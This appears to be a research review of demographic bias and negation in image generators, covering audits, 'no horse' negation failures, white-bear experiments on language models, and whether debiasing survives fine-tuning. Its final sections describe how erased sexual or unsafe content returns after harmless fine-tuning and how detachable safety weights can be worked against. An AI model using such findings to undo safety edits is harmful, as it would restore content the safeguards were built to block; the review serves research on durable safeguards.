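OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain little about who appears in pictures. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its successor, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, test whether the systems block content such as sexual images and violence, but neither reports the mix of people for neutral prompts. A March 2025 card apparently did. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the card found GPT-4o's pictures of people more diverse than DALL-E 3's, though still skewed. OpenAI may still run such tests, but outsiders now have to rely on audits.

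Balestri's audit of Google's and OpenAI's image generators dates from January 2026, two years after the Gemini episode. Both companies' generators still depicted white people. The audit's classifier labelled none of the 1,600 people in Google's pictures as Black or Asian, and only 38 of OpenAI's 1,600 as Black and 6 as Asian.

Balestri's audit cannot establish that Google relaxed its correction and the old default returned. Google had by then replaced Imagen 2 with a different model. Balestri also used Google's programming interface, to which the correction may never have applied. The errors of 2024 occurred in the Gemini app, which Raghavan described as separate from the underlying models. And Google's pictures showed mostly women, whereas earlier audits often found a male default.

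Google's pictures may also have been less uniform than the race labels suggest. Their measured skin tones varied more than those in OpenAI's pictures and included medium tones, although Balestri notes that make-up and lighting affected the measurements.

Other evidence is thinner. In Gupta and Brown's preliminary comparison, GPT-image-1, an OpenAI generator, seemed less gender-biased than the open models for four of five occupations. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found mostly light skin in most of the 12 occupations it tested with gender-neutral prompts, but used only ten pictures per occupation and model. The historical pictures from Meta's generator improved within days, but nobody seems to have measured occupational stereotypes before and after. None of these audits tracks one generator from before a correction until after the company relaxed it, so they cannot show whether an old default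 returned or never went away, let alone detect rebound.

Refusals to draw white people seem to have become less common. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) requested 80 pictures of white people from each of 27 generators, including two recent ones from Google. All 27 produced faces that the researchers could score, but they do not report refusal rates, so some requests may have failed.

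The same audit found that, in every generator, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people on both main automated measures of attractiveness. Every prompt in this main comparison named a group, and none mentioned looks. The measures themselves may favour white faces, but the gap between white and Black people was about twice as large in the generated faces as in photographs of real people. Correcting the mix of people would not remove this bias, because a generator could show equal numbers of each group and still draw some groups more flatteringly than others.

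## Does telling a generator what to leave out make it appear?

Telling many image generators to leave something out makes it more likely to appear. For example, adding "no horse" to a prompt for a picture of a bathroom makes a horse far more likely to appear than not mentioning horses at all. This is the model counterpart of immediate enhancement, an increase during suppression. But "no horse" rarely produces a horse more often than asking for one does, and some commercial generators now follow simple instructions to leave something out almost every time. Nearly all of this research concerns objects, not stereotypes.

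### Why "no horse" can produce a horse

In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared this failure with the white bear experiment. When asked for pictures without a named object, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the object about 75% of the time. They didn't measure how often it drew the same objects when the prompt didn't mention them. That rate was probably low, because the objects had little to do with the rest of the prompt.

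Hwang and colleagues blamed the text encoder. If CLIP treated "not" as subtraction, its embedding of "A not B" would resemble the embedding of A minus that of B. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 to A minus B, 0.79 to A plus B, and 0.86 to A plus B plus the embedding of the word "not". CLIP therefore seems to add "not" to the other words instead of using it to subtract B. They argue that an encoder of this type combines words by taking weighted averages, which makes it hard to subtract one word's meaning from another's.

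Newer evidence suggests that the encoder is only part of the problem. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that mention something without asking for it to be shown. They trained a simple classifier to tell "no book in sight" from "a book in sight" using only the encoder's vector for the word "book". It was right for 95% to 100% of such prompts, depending on the encoder, so the vector contains some information about the negation.

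A classifier could manage this by detecting that "no" was nearby, even if the encoder had no usable representation of absence. But the generator Qwen-Image uses a language model as its encoder, so Huang and colleagues could ask the encoder whether the object would be visible. It correctly answered no for every negated prompt, yet the object still appeared in 64% of Qwen-Image's pictures.

The negation seems to get lost in the part of the generator that removes the noise. Huang and colleagues measured attention, the weight this part gives to each word, in three open-weight generators, which anyone can download. The name of a negated object received 79% to 85% as much attention as the same name in a prompt requesting the object. Words such as "no" received only 46% to 73% as much as an ordinary word. Unwanted objects appeared more often when their names received a larger share of the attention,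 though this doesn't prove that the attention caused them to appear.

Changing a generator's internal activity can remove things that the prompt fails to keep out. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, found that two generators, SDXL and FLUX, still tended to draw pink elephants, white bears and gorillas that the prompt said to leave out, even when SDXL had a negative prompt. They recorded how internal activity differed between prompts that included one of these animals and prompts that didn't, then shifted the activity towards that of the prompts without the animal. As they strengthened the shift, the animal gradually disappeared.

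### The choice of comparison

Huang and colleagues gave eight generators prompts that ruled out an object, such as a scene "with no book in sight". As a control, they replaced the object's name with a blank and counted how often the object still appeared. The five open-weight generators drew the object in at most 2% of the control pictures, but in 34% to 64% of pictures when the prompt named it and ruled it out. This is a very large immediate enhancement compared with never naming the object.

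OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 drew the object in 2% of pictures whether or not the prompt banned it. Two other commercial generators drew it more often with the ban than without it (12% against 3% for Google's Nano Banana, and 8% against 2% for Ideogram), but the margins of error were at least as large as the differences. An AI model labelled the pictures, and its labels for this type of prompt agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators.

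A second experiment used prompts that mentioned an object without requesting it. In some, a person imagined or remembered the object. Others used it in a comparison, such as a coach "as fierce as a tiger". Huang and colleagues then added a sentence saying that no such object should appear. The table shows how often the object appeared. Where it gives a single figure, that is the pooled result for the five open-weight generators.

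| Prompt | Generator | Never named | Named, no ban | Named and forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "no X" | Open-weight | 0–2% | Not tested | 34–64% |
| Plain "no X" | GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | Not tested | 2% |
| Imagined object | Open-weight | 2–3% | 86% | 85% |
| Imagined object | GPT-Image-1.5 | 8% | 89% | 14% |
| Comparison | Open-weight | 2–3% | 54% | 66% |
| Comparison | GPT-Image-1.5 | 5% | 57% | 8% |

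GPT-Image-1.5 left out the banned object in most cases. The five open-weight generators did not, and for comparisons, all five drew it more often after the ban than before.

The increase is the best evidence here that a ban does more than name the object, because the prompt already named it before the ban was added. However, the ban also repeats the name, which alone could make the object more likely to appear. A fair control would repeat the name without forbidding anything. Some of the 12-point difference could also be chance, since the baseline has 256 pictures, compared with 581 for the ban.

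The right control is the prompt the user would otherwise have written. Someone who wants an ordinary bathroom would not normally mention horses, so the control is a prompt that never names one. Compared with that prompt, adding "no horse" makes an open-weight generator more likely to draw a horse. If the user's prompt already compares a coach to a tiger, the control is the same prompt without the instruction to leave the tiger out.

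The control participants in Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis concentrated on the target thought, so their condition is closer to a prompt that requests the object than to one that never names it.

### Why GPT-Image-1.5 does better

GPT-Image-1.5 rewrites prompts before it draws, and OpenAI doesn't show users the rewritten versions. Huang and colleagues therefore tested two other rewriters on the open-weight generators. In prompts that excluded an object, Ideogram's rewriter dropped the object's name 95% of the time. Qwen's kept the name 98% of the time and stated that the object was absent.

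Leaving the object out of the prompt worked much better than forbidding it. The generators never drew an object that the rewriter had dropped, apart from a few prompts where it was a normal part of the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. They drew it in 35% of pictures when the rewritten prompt explicitly excluded it. Qwen's rewriter raised Qwen-Image's rate from 64% to 81%, although it lowered the rate for the other four generators.

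GPT-Image-1.5 may succeed because it uses the same method, because its image model is better, or both. If its rewriter deletes the forbidden word, the image model has nothing to suppress.

Some common measures of picture quality also give developers little reason to fix the problem. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made from the same negated prompt, one with the forbidden object and one without. CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, scored the picture with the forbidden object higher in 75% of pairs. VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about pictures, did so in only 5%.

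### Forbidden objects compared with requested ones

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that exclude an object with a baseline of prompts that request it. Their benchmark, T2I-NSI, puts these prompts in pairs. For example, one prompt asks for a rural highway with an ambulance on it, and the other asks for the same highway without one. Three open-weight generators each generated images for about 152,000 pairs, using the same random seed for both images in each pair.

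Three automatic checkers scored how clearly the object or feature appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the benchmark took the middle score. The negation sensitivity index is the difference between the two pictures:

NSI = R₊ − R₋

Here R₊ is the score when the prompt asks for the object, and R₋ is the score when the prompt says to leave it out. A perfect generator would have a combined score of 1. A combined score of 0 means the negation made no difference, and a negative one means the object was clearer when the prompt said to leave it out than when it asked for it.

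| Generator | Pairs | NSI |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 151,970 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 151,970 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |

The commercial generators received different prompts from the open-weight models, but the gap remained when Gautam and colleagues gave the open-weight models the commercial generators' prompts. The open-weight models then averaged 0.027, compared with 0.093 for GPT-Image-1.5.

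All the scores are positive but small, so on average, telling a generator to leave something out made it slightly less visible than asking for it. Human raters checked pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 and still saw the unwanted object or feature in 87% of the pictures whose prompts said to leave it out.

Gautam and colleagues also looked for inversion, in which the object appears when the prompt forbids it but not when the prompt asks for it. The automatic scores showed this in five of about 456,000 comparisons across the open-weight models, and human raters found it in three of 600.

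These figures show that generators don't reverse positive and negative prompts. They are weaker evidence about immediate enhancement, because the test could rarely detect it. A pair could count as an inversion only if the object scored 0.3 or less in the positive picture, which happened in about 0.6% of pairs. A generator that nearly always draws an ambulance when asked can hardly draw one more often when told not to. When this requirement was dropped, the object's score was more than 0.10 higher under negation in 4% to 8% of pairs. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the index for a single pair typically varied by about 0.05 from one seed to another.

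The index also exaggerates how badly generators fail. One of the three checkers, CLIP, gave nearly the same score to pictures with and without the object, which can hide successful removals. On a representative sample, human raters counted 6.2% of pairs as clear successes, while the automatic scores put 0.5% in that category. The human and automatic categories agreed little more often than expected by chance. The comparison between generators is more useful than the size of any one score.

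GPT-Image-1.5 looks much worse on T2I-NSI than in the study by Huang and colleagues, partly because T2I-NSI includes harder negations, such as an "unopened" plant or an object that is "not on the table", where much of the scene should stay the same. Also, no human checked GPT-Image-1.5's pictures for the benchmark. The model's score of 0.093 therefore doesn't contradict the finding that it leaves out a plainly forbidden object 98% of the time.

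The wording of a negation also mattered. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", 0.029 when it used a prefix, as in "unlit", and 0.027 when it used a negating phrase, such as "no streetlights". The other two open-weight models also did best with opposites and worst with negating phrases. Opposites describe what to draw more directly than negating phrases, which mainly describe what to leave out.

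Hwang and colleagues had already found that naming other objects to include raised the rate at which Stable Diffusion 2.1 left out the forbidden one from 24% to 48%. These replacements resemble the red Volkswagen in the white bear experiments, although that distractor reduced later rebound without making suppression itself easier.

### How negative prompts work

A negative prompt avoids the weak "no" by leaving the negation to arithmetic. The user writes "horse" in a separate field instead of writing "no horse" in the main prompt. At each step, the model makes two estimates of the noise in the unfinished picture, one guided by each prompt, and combines them:

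ε̂ = (1 + w) ε₊ − w ε₋

- ε₊ is the estimate guided by the main prompt.
- ε₋ is the estimate guided by the negative prompt, or by an empty prompt if there isn't one.
- w sets the strength of the guidance.
- ε̂ is the combined estimate that the model uses to remove noise.

If w is 7, the model multiplies the first estimate by eight and subtracts seven times the second. Anything the two estimates share mostly cancels, and anything found only in the first becomes stronger. This is another reason "no horse" in the main prompt can backfire. If the word "horse" pulls the first estimate towards a horse, the formula amplifies that pull.

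Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, examined when the subtraction takes effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per picture. The estimates for the main and negative prompts are based on the same unfinished picture, but neither affects the other until the subtraction. A negative prompt for "glasses" therefore can't target the right place until the main prompt has produced something like a face. Negative prompts for objects had the most influence at around the fifth step. If they targeted the right place too late, the object had already formed and stayed in the picture.

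Negative prompts usually work despite this delay. Ban and colleagues generated pictures from captions in six datasets, identified an object in each picture, and tried to remove it with a negative prompt. According to an AI judge, the object disappeared in 54% to 63% of cases, depending on which steps used the negative prompt. This is the opposite of immediate enhancement, because the negative prompt often removed an object that appeared without it.

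They also found an exception, which they call reverse activation. In one example, the main prompt alone produced a person without glasses, and so did adding "glasses" as a negative prompt throughout. But when they used the negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished picture had glasses.

Their explanation runs as follows:

1. At first the picture is almost featureless, so there are no glasses to remove.
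2. Subtracting the shape of an object from a plain background still leaves a mark in that shape.
3. The model has learned what real pictures look like, so its main estimate starts to turn the mark into the object.
4. While the negative prompt stays on, it cancels this tendency.
5. When the negative prompt stops, the tendency continues for several steps and the object forms.

This meets the definition of rebound used here, because the object appeared after suppression ended, in a picture that would not have contained it without suppression. The control is also good, because it used the same main prompt with no negative prompt. But suppression and rebound both happen within one picture and leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't affect the next picture.

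The evidence is limited. Ban and colleagues show two examples of reverse activation and don't report how often it happens. They tested step 3 on five pairs of prompts with ten seeds each, and found that a negative prompt pushed the main estimate towards the forbidden object. For step 5, they showed that consecutive noise estimates are up to 99.5% similar. This is weaker support, because one step changes a picture only slightly, so the estimates would probably be similar anyway.

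*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) treats the push towards the forbidden object as a possible way to steer a picture towards less conventional designs, though the push is a nuisance when someone wants to remove an object.

### White bear experiments on language models

Two studies of language models test Wegner's ideas more directly, because researchers can measure how likely a model is to write a forbidden word even if it never does.

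In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues gave nine open models prompts that named a topic and told the model not to mention a certain word. To mimic cognitive load, they followed each prompt with as many as 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of distracting text. They measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

They report that rebound appears immediately after the instruction and grows with longer distracting text or text related to the topic. But they measured rebound as the forbidden word's probability at a given point minus its average probability after the longest distracting texts. The word was in the prompt in both cases. A positive result therefore means the word was more likely soon after it appeared in the prompt than much later. Ordinary repetition of recent words could produce this, even if the instruction had said "mention"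 instead of "do not mention".

The published figures also conflict with the claim about length. For eight of the nine models, the effect fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distracting texts. The effect also has to approach zero with the longest texts, because they are the baseline. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no effect or a negative one.

Mann and colleagues created a better control, matching prompts without the instruction, and defined a score for comparing the two, but their results tables don't report that score. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether forbidding a word makes it more likely to appear than never mentioning it.

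They also switched off the attention heads in one model, Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Attention heads are small components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, and 30% made it less likely. These opposing effects resemble Wegner's two processes, but heads that promote recently read words are useful for many tasks, so they may not be checking for a forbidden word.

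*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) included both baselines. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of the same task, such as describing an arctic environment. In one version they didn't mention white bears, in another they asked the model to include a white bear, and in another they told it not to mention white bears. They then trained classifiers to detect the concept in the model's internal activity. The table shows the average scores at three of the model's layers, where 1 means the classifier assigned a 100% probability that the concept was present.

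| Layer | Never mentioned | Forbidden | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned, but usually slightly harder to detect than a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati take the first comparison as evidence that a forbidden concept persists inside the model. They say a full white bear effect would require the forbidden concept to be easier to detect than the requested one, but this did not happen consistently.

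In an early layer, when they looked only at the last token of the text, the forbidden concept instead scored higher, at 0.67 against 0.37 for the requested one. In their sample prompts, however, the ban ends with the words "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description". The forbidden concept may have scored higher simply because its name was closer to the token they measured.

A classifier could also detect a forbidden concept just because the prompt contains its name. To check this, the researchers used prompts that forbade the concept by describing it, for example as a large white mammal living in the Arctic, instead of naming it. The concept was still far easier to detect than in prompts that never mentioned it, and the same was true in two other language models. The classifier therefore wasn't just matching the name, although the description still conveys the idea of a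 white bear.

The model's written answers show little sign of rebound. It used the concept's name in 48% of answers when asked to include the concept and in 10% when the prompt never mentioned it. The reported rate when the concept was forbidden is 0%, because the researchers had removed answers that broke the ban. They kept 375 of 408 answers, so even if all 33 missing answers broke the ban, the rate would be 8%, slightly below the 10% for prompts that never mentioned the concept.

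The answers that obeyed the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. But answers were closer still when the ban concerned something unrelated, such as flowers. The small increase may therefore come from receiving any ban at all. (The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers removed answers only when they named the forbidden concept.)

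### From objects to stereotypes

None of these experiments tested an instruction to leave out a gender or racial stereotype. T2I-NSI covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Ramnauth and Scassellati included socially sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, but they tested whether a model mentions a subject, not whether it links a group to a role or trait.

The results for objects may not carry over to stereotypes, because the two start from different baselines. A horse almost never appears in a bathroom unless the prompt names one, so naming it can greatly increase the rate. Men already appear in most pictures of chief executives when the prompt doesn't mention gender, so adding "not a man" could fail to remove them but can't add many more.

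The 62 user-written prompts collected by Huang and colleagues offer a closer comparison. Most of the negations in them removed something the subject would normally have, such as a face, a nose or a shoe's laces. GPT-Image-1.5 drew the unwanted feature in 28% of these pictures, compared with 2% for objects in the artificial prompts. The open-weight generators drew it in 67% to 72%. A human check suggests that the automatic labels somewhat inflated these rates. But if normal features are harder to remove than unrelated objects, banning a stereotype might often have little effect, which would be failed suppression rather than immediate enhancement.

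DeCoDi and the steering method of He, Xue and colleagues both push pictures away from a generator's default group by naming it and using arithmetic similar to a negative prompt's, and both made that group much rarer. The instruction "Please avoid gender bias" names no group, so its small effect on Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't show what happens when a prompt forbids one by name. To find out, a tester could compare "a photo of a CEO" with the same prompt plus "not a man", using a generator that draws men about 60% of the time. A third version that mentions men without forbidding them would show how much of any change comes from the word "man" alone.

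## Do stereotypes come back stronger when the correction is undone?

The evidence so far suggests that stereotypes don't come back stronger. Only one published experiment seems to have debiased an image generator, trained it further and compared the result with a proper control. Where the model had a clear stereotype to begin with, the stereotype either relapsed partway towards the control's level or did not return at all. It never rebounded above that level, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest rebound. Researchers have more often tested whether erased content, such as sexual images, returns, and one of those results did exceed the control.

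### Four versions of one model

He and colleagues used Unified Concept Editing, which computes new weights with a formula, to balance the numbers of men and women that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws in six occupations. They then fine-tuned the edited model on pictures unrelated to the edit. As a control, they gave the unedited model the same fine-tuning.

They did this with four kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. LoRA keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The training data for these three methods were 1,220 pictures in the style of the comic Naruto. DreamBooth teaches a model one particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs.

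Fine-tuning alone can shift a stereotype, so a fine-tuned control is a better comparison than the original model. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) makes the same point about language models, noting that studies usually compare a model fine-tuned on debiased text only with the original, which leaves it unclear whether the debiased text or the fine-tuning itself made the difference.

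He and colleagues' test of unsafe content shows how much the choice matters. They judged 50 pictures from each version, using prompts that tend to produce such content. The original model produced 10 unsafe pictures, the edited model produced 2, and the edited model produced 11 after LoRA fine-tuning. Next to the original, 11 looks like a slight rebound. But the control produced 14, so the comic pictures had made unsafe content more common by themselves, and the edited model had only relapsed. (With 50 pictures per version, the gap between 11 and 14 could easily be chance.)

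### What happened to the gender balance

The table gives the results for all six occupations. A value of 0.5 means balance. In the last four columns, the first number is for the edited model after fine-tuning and the second is for the control.

| Occupation | Original | Edited | Full fine-tuning | DoRA | LoRA | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.42 / 0.93 | 0.49 / 0.94 |
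| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.97 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.94 | 0.58 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.96 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.43 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.62 |

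In the full fine-tuning test, the edit lowered the value for CEOs from 0.88 to 0.50, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.70. That is a little less than halfway from 0.50 to the control's 0.93, so the stereotype came back only in part.

The first four occupations, which were clearly skewed in the original model, give 16 comparisons across four kinds of fine-tuning. The edited model ended below the control in 15 of them and equal to it in the other (hairdressers under DreamBooth). He and colleagues do not report this count, which is a reading of their table. They mainly compared the fine-tuned model with the edited one, because they wanted to know whether edits last.

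For these four occupations, the stereotype came back only about an eighth of the way after fine-tuning. The average value was 0.56 after the edit, 0.60 after the edit and fine-tuning, and 0.87 in the control. The paper's conclusion that edits generally fail to persist is therefore too pessimistic for these occupations. Its measure of lost edits is the absolute change from the edited model, which also counts changes away from the stereotype. Six of the 16 results moved in that direction, including the value for CEOs under LoRA, which fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

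Teachers and lawyers were close to balance from the start, so there was little stereotype to suppress. Three of their eight results are above the control, by at most 8 points. The outlier is teachers under LoRA, where the share of the gender that had been a slight majority fell to 0.24 in the edited model but stayed at 0.59 in the control. This is a new imbalance rather than the return of an old one.

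### What the values measure

He and colleagues define their measure as the distance between the share of women and 50%, so 0 means parity. Their appendix rescales this distance to run from 0 to 1. Neither definition fits the table well. The first definition can't exceed 0.5, yet most of the original values do. Under the second, the edit would have left CEOs with a 75–25 split and made lawyers more lopsided. The fall to 0.24 for teachers would also be an improvement, but He and colleagues call it the most serious loss of the correction.

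The values make more sense as the share of pictures showing the gender that people associate with the occupation, such as men for CEOs and women for housekeepers. Even then, the value of 0.98 for farmers can't be a simple proportion of 30 pictures, since 29 out of 30 is 0.97 and 30 out of 30 is 1. The values may be averages of the probabilities that CLIP, the gender classifier, assigned to each picture. Under both readings, a lower value means less of the stereotype for the four skewed occupations, so the comparison with the control comes out the same.

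### How much 30 pictures can show

Each value rests on 30 pictures per occupation. The standard error of a share p based on n pictures is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 80% and 30 pictures, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. A difference between two such models has a margin of about 20 points. (If the values are average probabilities, the error may be smaller but not larger.)

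For CEOs under full fine-tuning, the edited model was 23 points below the control, with a margin of error of about 19 points, so that gap is probably real. The 20-point rise after fine-tuning has a margin of about 24 points and could be chance, so the table's textbook example of relapse is not firmly established.

The DreamBooth results also suggest how noisy the values are. According to He and colleagues, their version of DreamBooth adds a new word for the subject and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, it shouldn't affect a prompt for a lawyer. Yet the unedited model went from 0.45 to 0.62 for lawyers and from 0.83 to 0.70 for hairdressers. Either the description is incomplete or chance alone can move a value by 17 points. If it's chance, the only complete relapse in the table would be noise too.

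The case against rebound therefore rests on the consistency of the 16 comparisons, not on any single one. They are not fully independent, since they all start from the same edited model, but 15 of them would rarely come out in the same direction by chance alone.

In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the control was already at 0.90 or higher, so a rebound could add at most 10 points. This ceiling can't explain why the edited model ended 18 to 52 points below the control in those cases. The other five comparisons had more room for a rebound, and the edited model was between 0 and 19 points below the control. These five gaps are all within the margin of error, so a moderate rebound could have gone unnoticed even in the comparisons best suited to showing it.

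A tester can work out in advance how many pictures would be enough. To detect a rise from p₁ in the control to p₂ in the edited and fine-tuned model, each of the two needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 80% to 85%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 pictures per model.

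| Control | After edit and fine-tuning | Pictures needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |
| 80% | 90% | about 200 |
| 80% | 95% | about 70 |
| 80% | 100% | about 30 |

If 80% of a generator's pictures originally matched a stereotype, a test with 30 pictures could reliably detect a rebound only if the share rose to 100%. Newer studies use larger samples, but they are still small for this purpose. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), for example, tested corrections on the newer generator FLUX with 100 pictures per profession, enough to detect a rise of about 13 percentage points from 80%. It compared the model before and after correction, which shows whether the correction works but not what happens when later training weakens it. To estimate the average rebound across occupations, a tester could spread the 900 pictures over many occupations, as long as the stereotypes were of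 similar strength.

The gender results cover only Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. He et al. also tried Unified Concept Editing on the larger SDXL, but it produced grey, noisy pictures. Classifier error is a smaller concern. CLIP may be less accurate at telling men from women in comic-style drawings, but the control's images are in the same style, so the errors should be similar in both.

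### Other tests of debiased models

No other published study seems to have fine-tuned a debiased generator for an unrelated purpose and compared its stereotyping with that of a never-debiased control. One of the few that come close, *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), used a program to search for prompts that make a generator's bias as strong as possible. It then continued debiasing an already debiased version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using either these prompts or ordinary occupation prompts. The share of men fell further, and training on the difficult prompts made the model more resistant to them. Because the experiment added suppression rather than removing it, it provides little evidence about rebound.

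The search can test prompts outside a correction's range. It looks for a debiased model's worst prompts, so it will find some that produce mostly men, but that would be rebound in the looser sense only if the original model drew fewer men for the same prompts. The corrections described earlier mostly weakened outside their range without reversing, as Unified Concept Editing did when Shen and colleagues tested it on other occupations.

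A stereotype did get stronger in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but this happened while the correction was active. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports that prompts asking for less bias weakened the link between high-status occupations and white people or men. But the same prompts strengthened the link between nurses and women, and between postal workers and Black people, although videos of postal workers had leaned towards white people without the instruction.

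This counts as immediate enhancement, an increase during suppression. It may happen simply because the instruction adds Black people to every kind of video, which would reduce the stereotype for occupations that people associate with white people and increase it for those they associate with Black people.

### Erased concepts after fine-tuning

In experiments on erased content, which come closer to human suppression, harmless fine-tuning often brings the content back. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, a detector recognised the erased person in 14% of pictures before fine-tuning and 95% after. With Unified Concept Editing, the share rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, and erasure weakened by no more than about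 two percentage points in any of the four tasks. This fits the gender results, where an edit made with the same method mostly survived. Gender corrections made by other methods may not last as well.

The comparison before and after fine-tuning did not include a never-erased control, so even a rise to 95% can't be classified as relapse or rebound. Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theory of why erased content returns. In a simplified, linear diffusion model, they prove that

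‖P ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ

- ‖P ∇L‖ is the strength with which fine-tuning pushes on the part of the model that used to hold the erased concept.
- 1 − α is the proportion of noise in the picture at a given step.
- γ measures the overlap between the erased concept and what the new pictures teach, and is 0 if the overlap is zero.

Any overlap therefore disturbs the erasure. A second result shows that even a weak push can cause a large change if the new pictures vary little in the features that matter for the erased concept. Both results set a minimum for the disturbance, but neither determines whether the concept ends up above or below its original level. The theory explains why erasure is fragile but does not predict rebound.

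In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show that very little fine-tuning can partly restore erased concepts. They erased several concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six existing methods, then trained each resulting model on four photographs of one dog. When prompted for Van Gogh's style, the models produced it in up to 10 percentage points more of the pictures than before this training, and sexual content often increased by more than that. The study can't show whether any concept exceeded its original level, because it measures each change against the erased model and its recovery tables don't include a model that never underwent erasure.

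They attribute the recovery to certain attention heads that hardly change during fine-tuning, and argue that an erasure stored in them is easily undone. When the 30 steadiest heads were left untouched during erasure, the share of pictures from ordinary prompts that showed one erased object rose by 6 percentage points after fine-tuning, compared with 34 when no heads were protected. But protecting 30 random heads limited the rise to 2 points, and protecting the 30 least steady ones limited it to 4. Steadiness may therefore not be what matters, although protecting the steadiest heads worked better against prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

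The best test with a control comes from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They suppressed sexual content in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods, each in two versions, then fine-tuned the resulting models on three sets of cartoon pictures. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model in the same way. They tested all the models on five sets of prompts. In all 60 comparisons, the suppressed model produced less sexual content than the control. On the four sets of prompts most likely to produce sexual content, it appeared on average in 51% of the control's pictures and in 17% to 29% of the suppressed models' pictures.

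In one of the 60 cases, the suppressed model had a higher rate than the original (19% versus 14%), but the control's rate was higher still (23%). Comparing the suppressed model only with the original would have wrongly suggested a rebound, as with the unsafe pictures in He and colleagues' study.

### One result above the control

Kim, Choi and colleagues also report a case that does meet the definition of rebound. They stored the suppression in a separate set of LoRA weights, which a developer can attach or detach. They trained the model on five photographs of sneakers with these weights attached. When they detached the weights, 62% of the test pictures were harmful, compared with 32% for a control model trained on the same photographs without the suppressing weights.

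Their explanation is that the fine-tuning learned to work against the suppression. Write W₀ for the original weights, S for the suppressing weights and F for those that the fine-tuning adds:

1. During fine-tuning, the model uses W₀ + S + F.
2. F learns to draw the sneakers but also picks up part of the opposite of S.
3. While S stays attached, the two partly cancel, and the suppressed content partly returns. This is relapse.
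4. When the developer removes S, the model uses W₀ + F. Nothing now cancels the opposite of S, so the content becomes more common than if S had never been there.

Two further demonstrations support this account. Subtracting S from the original model made it produce explicit pictures for prompts that were only suggestive. Subtracting F from the original model made explicit pictures somewhat less common, even for prompts that asked for them, as one would expect if F contains the opposite of S.

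The control is the right one, and a gap of 30 points is large. But this is a single demonstration with five training photographs, and it tested harmful content rather than stereotypes. The extra content appeared only because the model had learned something new while the suppression was active. If nobody trains the model during that time, removing the correction restores the original model, so it can't cause a rebound.

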